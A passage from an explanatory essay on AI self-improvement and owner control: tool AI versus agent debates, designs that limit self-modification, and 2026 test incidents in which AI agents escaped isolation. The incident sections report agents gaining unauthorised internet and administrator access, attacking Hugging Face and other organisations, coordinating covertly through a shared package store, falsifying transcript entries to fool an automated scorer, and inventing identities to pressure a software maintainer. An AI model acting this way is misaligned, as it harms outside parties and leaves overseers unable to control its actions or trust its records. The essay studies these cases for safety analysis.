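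Accumulating improvements also requires testing. Turchin expects a more complex system to need much more testing, or else to build up faults with every change. The need for testing might slow a system that checks its work carefully, but it offers less protection against one that doesn't.

### Tools that only answer questions

All the designs so far allow the AI to act. Another approach is to build a system that only answers questions and leaves decisions to people. Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this a tool AI and used Google Maps as his example. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool calculates which action would do best by some measure and summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

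A tool AI can't rewrite its code, rent computers or train a successor, so it can't improve itself directly. But someone can still ask it how to build a better AI and follow its advice.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more specific design of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that might explain what people have observed, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would estimate the uncertainty of their results. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions, but it could help scientists with research or estimate whether an action proposed by an AI agent was likely to cause harm. If scientists used it for AI research, it would contribute to the improvement loop like any other tool.

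An AI that only answers questions may be dangerous even if people make all the decisions. *Tools want to become agents* considers asking such an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be better than anyone else at carrying out the plan, so the best plan might be to let it act, and perhaps to improve it first. The AI could recommend this without wanting anything. A careful owner could refuse, or ask only for plans that people can carry out, but would have to notice what the plan involved.

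### Whether tools can compete

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) argues that people will replace tools with agents because agents perform better. Part of the argument is economic. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another five to approve it. Making the AI a thousand times faster would not quite double the number of decisions, because the person would still need five minutes for each one. Competitors who remove the person avoid this limit, and their advantage grows as AI gets faster.

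People may also become poor supervisors. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of computers. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If reviewers rarely improve on an AI's decisions, its owner has little commercial reason to keep the reviewers, and those who remain may approve whatever they see.

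Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question, when to look something up and how to set up its own training. These are all actions, and some are forms of self-improvement. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act.

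The argument about commercial pressure is convincing. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them, and argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent even if nobody asks for that. The comparison between the best tool and the best agent is less useful to an owner, because it leaves out the harm of losing control. An owner might sensibly accept a slower system to keep control of it, much as a bank accepts slower payments so that it can require a second signature.

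Gwern's argument also doesn't show that agents must improve themselves. Today's agents get much of their ability from training on fixed collections of text, and the model is usually frozen by the time it acts. An owner can therefore let an agent act in the world without letting it choose its own training. How long such an agent remains competitive depends on how much an agent gains from learning while it works.

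### Dividing AI into services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI could be a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, instead of a single agent. In one of his examples, a system could translate better than any person without having plans for anything else. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually perform any task people wanted.

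Drexler answers the case for self-modifying agents by arguing that nobody would need them. AI research already consists of many separate tasks, such as designing networks, preparing data and testing results, and developers can automate these one at a time. This automation would speed up improvements in AI technology without any system rewriting itself. Drexler concludes that self-modifying agents become less useful as they become easier to build, because people would already have very capable services.

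He also distinguishes research on basic AI technology from applications that act in the world. He argues that people could guide and monitor the research from outside its fastest cycle, so their involvement need not slow it down much. If he is right, Gwern's economic argument is weaker for AI research, the area that matters most for self-improvement. But people would have to be able to tell from outside whether the research is going well, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they can do this for alignment research.

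Drexler and Gwern are partly answering different questions. Gwern asks which kind of system people will choose for a given job, and the spread of AI agents since 2016 supports his view. Drexler asks what drives improvement, and on that question his view has held up better, since the main advances still come from companies that divide the work among people and AI systems. Neither outcome rules out a self-modifying agent later.

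The services model organizes recursive improvement rather than preventing it. No single service improves itself, but the services together produce better services, including better ones for AI research. The feedback factor for the whole collection could reach 1 even if it is 0 for each service alone. Drexler accepts that the model carries many risks, including that such services could make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

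### Removing the reason to improve

If a system does try to improve itself, Omohundro thinks that outside limits will eventually fail, because a capable system would treat them as obstacles to its goal and look for ways around them. He predicted in his paper that such limits would lead to "an arms race of measures and countermeasures". The system would need to find only one approach that the owner had not anticipated.

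Omohundro was just as doubtful about a limit built into the system. In his talk, he imagined giving a machine a revulsion to changing itself, and expected it to look for another change that brought the same benefit without triggering the revulsion. For example, the chess robot gains 9,400 wins over 1,000 days by rewriting its search program. A penalty equal to 20,000 wins would stop it from doing that, but it would still gain 9,400 wins from any other change that improved its play as much and that the penalty didn't cover.

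*Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, agrees that a system will by default look for ways to defeat a simple block. It concludes that designers have to remove the incentive to improve, and objects to relying solely on a safety measure that the AI has an incentive to defeat. It also applies Arbital's Omni Test of whether an AI would still be safe if it knew everything and could do anything. A barrier fails this test because such an AI could get past it, while an AI with nothing to gain from improving itself might pass.

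A short time horizon can remove the incentive for slow self-improvement, but not for quick self-improvement. If the chess robot is designed to maximize its wins over only the next 30 days, spending ten days rewriting itself would reduce its wins from 1,500 to 1,200, so it has no reason to begin, even without a penalty. But if the rewrite took only one day, it would raise the robot's wins to 1,740.

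Arbital describes what a solution must achieve but doesn't offer one. Removing an incentive to self-improve requires shaping the system's goals, and developers can't yet do this reliably for any goal. The proposal also doesn't cover systems that improve themselves because they are instructed to. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their code because a program told them to, and would not have needed a goal of self-improvement.

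Ordinary outside limits, such as isolation and time limits, can still prevent accidents when systems like these aren't trying to escape them, and may give the owner some warning if one is. Omohundro's objection becomes stronger as systems become more capable and have more to gain from improving themselves.

### Which routes each design closes

An agent built on a neural network could improve itself through code mainly by changing its own scaffolding or the training code for its successors, so the table has no separate column for code. The table assumes that each restriction works as intended.

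| Design | Weights and architecture | Scaffolding and memory | Hardware | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Frozen model without lasting memory | Closed | Closed between tasks | Open | Open |
| Limits on computing and storage | Partly closed | Partly closed | Closed | Partly closed |
| Built-in weakness at programming | Partly closed | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed |
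| Tool or Scientist AI | Through people | Through people | Through people | Through people |
| Bounded services | Through other services | Through other services | Through other services | Through other services |
| No incentive to improve | On request | On request | On request | On request |

An owner can combine several of these designs. A frozen model with fixed scaffolding, no lasting memory and limited computing power would have very little room to improve itself. But none of the designs completely prevents improvement through successors, because a company could still ask even this restricted model to write part of the code for the company's next one.

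### When a model works on other models

Whether that code counts as self-improvement depends on whether the definition includes a model's successors. Turchin defines self-improvement as an agent changing itself to reach its goal better. By that definition, a model that writes training code for another model isn't improving itself, even if the other model replaces it a month later.

Including successors makes the definition harder to apply. Suppose a model writes a program that makes training 10 percent faster. This fits the definition if a company uses the program to train the model's replacement, but hardly anyone would call it self-improvement if the company uses it to train a small model that sorts letters. The information available to the model may not show which use the company intends, and inspecting the model's design would not show it either.

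Turchin suggests treating an AI and the people who work on it as a single self-improving organization. His 2018 example was Google, which had neural networks that designed other neural networks but still needed people for many steps. A company like this can improve itself while every model it uses stays frozen. On this view, restricting a model's design covers only one component of the system that is improving.

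In the comparison run where the first agent made all the modifications, that agent never changed, so it did not improve itself under Turchin's strict definition. Yet the agents it produced went from 20 to 39 percent on SWE-bench, almost two thirds of the gain that Zhang and colleagues achieved with full self-modification. The gains tapered off quickly because none of the better agents took over improving the others. A company whose AI researchers use each new model in their work removes that limit, even if none of its models can change itself.

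## How much control an owner keeps over an AI that does not improve itself

An AI that never improves itself can still do things its owner didn't ask for. In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute each found that their agents had acted against outside people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find the limits of what a model could do.

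### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

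Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had let the three researchers examine its records for six days. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes, but they believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

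OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package store, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were reaching the internet again within a day.

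Hugging Face noticed the attack first and locked the agents out on 13 July. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and then stopped the tests. By 23 July, it had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, though on 29 July it found one more version still running.

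### Two more testers find the same thing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them with access.

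The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

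Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in a set of test sessions that its first search had missed. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the setup prevented it. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. The session ended only when it reached its usage limit.

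The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes what AI agents did after the institute deliberately gave them internet access. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person in charge of it, who refused. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted as out of bounds. Those 17 occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, so such behavior was not rare for Mythos 5 under those conditions.

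| Case | Extent | Who found it first | From the start to the tester's discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Claude, first three incidents | 6 of 141,006 runs | Anthropic, in old records | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Claude, fourth incident | 1 session | Anthropic, in a further search | About 7 months |
| AISI's tests | 10 of 122 runs | AISI's security team | 3 days |

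Anthropic was at first able to reach two organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. At AISI, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### Whether the agents had improved themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't report any agent changing its own weights or building a successor. Anthropic's models worked in separate runs and used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. An AI can therefore depart from its owner's instructions and harm outsiders without improving itself.

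The OpenAI agents did become more capable as a group, however. They shared tools and notes, and an agent running out of budget handed its research to a newer one with the same task. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have reached, partly because some agents were willing to ruin their own chances in experiments that helped the others. Later agents also built on the work of earlier ones. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator rights. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

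This counts as self-improvement through scaffolding and memory, although nobody had designed the package store to serve as memory. It is hard to say how much the cooperation contributed. Wijk and colleagues note that some of it may have distracted the agents, which never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied.

Training also contributed. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had both become more common over the training runs behind the research model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the hidden original, and the training procedure rewarded it. OpenAI, not the model, was making the improvements, so a ban on self-improvement would not have prevented this behavior.

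### Obedience and recoverability

These cases involve two kinds of control. An AI is obedient if it stays within what its owner has asked for or allowed. It is recoverable if the owner can still stop it, study what it did and retrain it. Obedience failed in every case, though the testers share the blame for some. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and the Claude model that tried to quit had no way to do so. In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that by September the company was attributing the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

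Recoverability held up better, though not as well as the outcome suggests. All the testers could stop their agents once they knew what was happening, but the attack on Hugging Face was over by the time OpenAI knew. Many of the agents, including all those identified as the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which took away most of its strength. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was, and nobody seems to have intended it as a defence.

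The owner could also study what had happened, because the records survived and included the agents' written reasoning. But there was too much for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

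The agents also tried to falsify their records, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. These entries were all small tests, and there was no sign that any agent had erased its past actions. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means different logs.

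Finding the cause takes longer than finding out what happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to change their training, but it is too early to know whether this will help. OpenAI's most encouraging result so far is that its models' tendency to break into other systems during the benchmark fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products.

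Recovering the AI also doesn't undo the harm. OpenAI can lock away a model's weights, but that doesn't make Hugging Face's private data secret again.

### Whether a fixed level of capability is enough

A fixed level of capability helps because the owner can learn while the AI stays the same. OpenAI now has monitors that read its agents' reasoning, and it says these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A monitor that catches a model misbehaving this month will probably catch it next month if the model doesn't change, but if the model improves itself, the next version may plan in ways the monitor misses.

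But limited capability can't be the only reason OpenAI recovered its agents. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack. Agents aiming to keep themselves running would have had plenty of time to try, but these agents were trying to get a passing score. When Hugging Face locked them out, some noted that they had lost access and waited. The same abilities would have been more dangerous in agents with a different goal, such as avoiding shutdown.

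An AI's capability can also change while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed there were ones no model had solved. A model that is easy to control when one copy runs for an hour may be hard to control when a thousand copies run for a week. An owner who wants to keep capability fixed therefore has to limit how many copies run, how long they run, and what they can reach.

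Nobody can yet say at what level of capability an AI would become unrecoverable, but it would be beyond recovery if it could run on computers its owner can't reach or stop the people in charge from acting. The owner could also lose control without noticing if the AI could reliably falsify its records, or behave well during retraining and then return to its old conduct. The agents of July 2026 had begun to falsify records. They had also taken over an outside machine and used it as a base for the attack, though that is much easier than running a large model there. AISI writes that in several of its cases the "margin between failure and success was narrow" and that the outcome depended on alert people.

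Even well-informed experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. An owner who plans to stop at a safe level may therefore learn only afterwards that its AI has passed that level. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

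### Catastrophe without self-improvement

Some writers argue that an AI could do far worse than this without improving itself. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to take over the world. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala considers several ways for AI to gain one besides an intelligence explosion. Someone might run an AI on so much hardware that it thinks much faster than people or works in very many copies. Many AIs might gain the advantage together, or people might gradually hand over power to AIs because the AIs make better decisions.

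Sotala also argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe with less than this. An AI with what he calls a "major strategic advantage" could do enormous damage to human society without being able to rule it. It might need to excel at only one thing, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or persuasion, and could be mediocre at AI research. A limit on self-improvement would not stop such an AI if it already had that skill when its owner switched it on.

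Turchin and Denkenberger reach a similar conclusion in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They group possible catastrophes by the AI's stage of development, and the first group comes before an AI has begun to improve itself. In their scheme, the dangers vary with the AI's level, so stopping at a lower level changes which catastrophes are likely but does not rule them all out.

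These arguments show that catastrophe is possible without self-improvement, but not how likely it is. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on both sides. Hundreds of copies of a model that wasn't improving its own weights broke into a well-defended company, which supports Sotala's point about numbers. But the company detected them and shut them out, and at AISI a single sceptical person stopped the most elaborate attempt. A gradual handover of power would also give people time to change their minds, if they noticed it and could still reverse it. An AI that keeps improving itself could overcome these defences one after another, so preventing self-improvement probably lowers the risk.

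### Control for whom

The claim that self-improvement would put human goals second assumes that the owner's goals are good for other people. But an AI that obeys perfectly will help an owner who wants to commit fraud or build a weapon. Recoverability doesn't prevent this, since an owner who can retrain an AI to be safer can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

*AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) covers the most serious version of this problem. So far, anyone trying to seize a country by force has needed many other people, including soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the government. These people can refuse, and their refusal has often ended coups. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group may no longer need their consent.

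Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person instead of the law. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that other people, perhaps including the army, then use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

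The first two dangers can arise without self-improvement, because they require only capable AI that does what someone has trained it to do. Self-improvement makes the third more likely, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else. Self-improvement could also spread a secret loyalty if a disloyal model helped to train its successors. Restricting self-improvement would therefore protect somewhat against a coup, but less than it would against an AI that acts for itself.

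Davidson and colleagues recommend remedies that would reduce what a single owner can do with an AI. They want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the people who run them, and they want outsiders to inspect the systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that several institutions share access to powerful AI. A society may therefore want to limit an owner's control for much the same reason that the owner wants to limit the AI.

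### What the restriction costs

The restriction's main drawback for the owner is slower progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies start level and each makes one unit of progress a year. One keeps its AI out of AI research. The other lets its AI help, and its research becomes 50 percent faster every year. After three years, the first company has made 3 units of progress and the second has made about 7.1 (1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375). At its own pace, the first company would need more than four further years to reach 7.1. If the AI's help instead brings a single 50 percent gain that doesn't compound, the second company has made only 4.5 units, and the first is a year and a half behind.

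A company that prevents its AI from improving itself therefore falls furthest behind its competitors if each improvement speeds up the next, which is also when the restriction matters most. If it falls far enough behind, it may also lose the customers and investors that allow it to influence how anyone builds AI.

A strict version of the restriction also makes the product less useful, because the agent can't keep its notes or tools. OpenAI deliberately trained persistence into the research model behind most of the attack, and it describes that trait as crucial for complex tasks. An owner who removes such traits also removes some of what people pay for.

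A restriction also harms people outside the company. If faster AI research would have led to a medical treatment five years sooner, the delay hurts people who fall ill in the meantime. This is a serious objection to a long restriction, though it holds only if the faster research would go well.

To decide whether the restriction is worthwhile, the owner has to compare what it gives up with the risk it removes, which is only part of the risk of losing control. Suppose the owner would lose 1,000 units of value by losing control, and the restriction lowers the probability of that from 5 percent to 3 percent. The restriction then removes 20 of the 50 units of expected loss. The other 30 remain because some AI is dangerous without improving itself. Better monitoring might remove some of that remaining risk while requiring the owner to give up less, since AISI needed only an hour to stop its agents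 once it had noticed them.

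## How AI is improved with AI today, and which steps still need people

An owner has to know where self-improvement happens in order to restrict it. At today's AI companies, it happens in the improvement loop, where employees use the current model to help make the next one. This loop improves the company, its models and its computers as a whole.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that people have for years used models to write code for later models. The models now do more of the steps and work longer without help.

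Most of the detailed evidence is about Anthropic, and much of it comes from Anthropic itself. In June 2026, the company warned that recursive self-improvement might be near, only days after filing to sell shares to the public (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Sceptics saw the warning as business strategy. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to check how the company defined each one.

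### One turn of the loop

The loop begins when someone chooses a research question, such as how to make training cheaper. People still choose most of these questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when to abandon an idea.

Anthropic tested a small part of this skill. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had made a poor choice, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 percent of the time and the later Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models'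 suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude can often improve on a researcher's mistake, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

AI has taken over much more of the programming. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure counts only production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more when they include experimental code and short scripts. The share of lines is a poor measure of effort, because an engineer may spend a morning deciding what a thousand lines should do. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

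Another copy of Claude reviews each proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People also review the code, and Anthropic says their review has become a bottleneck.

Claude can also run experiments well if someone sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how slow the original program was, and that real training runs speed up far less.

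In a longer project, AI agents tested how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

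Results are harder to judge without written scoring rules, and people still decide which results to trust. Anthropic says work with its most capable models has produced far more ideas and tools than its employees can pursue, so people also have more to judge than before.

The company then puts the best ideas into a large training run. People decide when to start it and how much computing power to use, while AI helps keep it running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

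An AI can already carry out a small training run by itself. Conitzer gave a commercial AI a single prompt to train a language model from scratch, and it did. The model was poor, which he attributes largely to the small scale. Outside reviewers have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

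After training, the company tests the model. AI systems do much of the grading, as they did in UK AISI's sabotage tests, but people decide whether to release the model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding software flaws.

A new model can help develop the next one as soon as employees start using it in their research, even before its public release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. Its staff were already using its most capable internal model.

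### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has tried to measure, with a single number, how much of the work AI does across all these steps. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how employees did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI was doing.

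The ratings use the research institute Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, AI at level 3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work reached level 5.

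These numbers are self-reported, and the model rated itself. Because the scale has thresholds, a modest improvement could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once. Claude's 26 percent of the work may also produce less than 26 percent of the progress, since the tasks it leads may be the routine ones.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements.

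The more often people have to step in, the slower the loop can run. An Anthropic study from autumn 2026 found that the company's agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for someone to answer a question or approve a step. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes" that all needed attention.

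### Whether progress has become faster

A company could automate much of its work without improving its models any faster. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

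METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The main result, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published lower estimates of "at least" 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

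*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds two of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

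METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company says publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR's assessment is still more credible than a company's announcement, because METR had seen the evidence and could say that its conclusions depended on redacted material.

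Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, employees who used the best internal model estimated about twelve times as much. METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence because people gave little thought to their answers in informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

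Even if the twelvefold speedup were accurate for individuals, the company might only double its pace. Suppose AI makes some work twelve times faster, and that work used to take 55 percent of a project's time. The project now takes about 50 percent (45 + 55/12) as long as before. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 45 percent as long. This is Amdahl's law: the parts that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, slow human code review is one such part.

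Opinion has shifted quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. After METR's assessment, he extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. That forecast assumes the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the first 26 percent, which seems unlikely if they mostly require judgment.

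### When the loop would sustain itself

The loop may still need people even if the pace of improvement doubles. Whether it does depends on the feedback factor *r*, the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If *r* is below 1, the rounds of further improvement multiply the value of a discovery by 1 / (1 − *r*), which is 2 at *r* = 0.5 and 10 at *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the loop sustains itself.

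It is hard to tell from the first few rounds which case applies. Three rounds, counting the original discovery as the first, produce a total of 2.7 units at *r* = 0.9 and 3.3 at *r* = 1.1. Errors in the benchmarks could easily hide that difference. After 20 rounds, the totals are about 9 and 57. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It adds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

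Nobody has measured *r*, but METR's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress in a given time and now makes two, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. AI then contributes 0.8 of the 2 units, so *r* is about 0.4. The table gives *r* under other assumptions.

| Current pace compared with before | Share of the increase due to AI | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
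| 1.3 times | 80% | 0.18 |
| 2 times | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 times | 80% | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 80% | 0.53 |

All these values are well below 1. They are probably a little low because the calculation ignores the help AI was already giving before October 2025. They are also averages over the past year. The value could rise as AI takes over more steps, or fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries. METR found no strong diminishing returns so far and thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

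### Whether computing power limits the loop

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so AI that produces ten times as many ideas may mostly increase the number waiting to be tested. METR did not see evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

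Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if this extra computing power is counted separately. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the computing power researchers use to try out ideas.

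Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack:

progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

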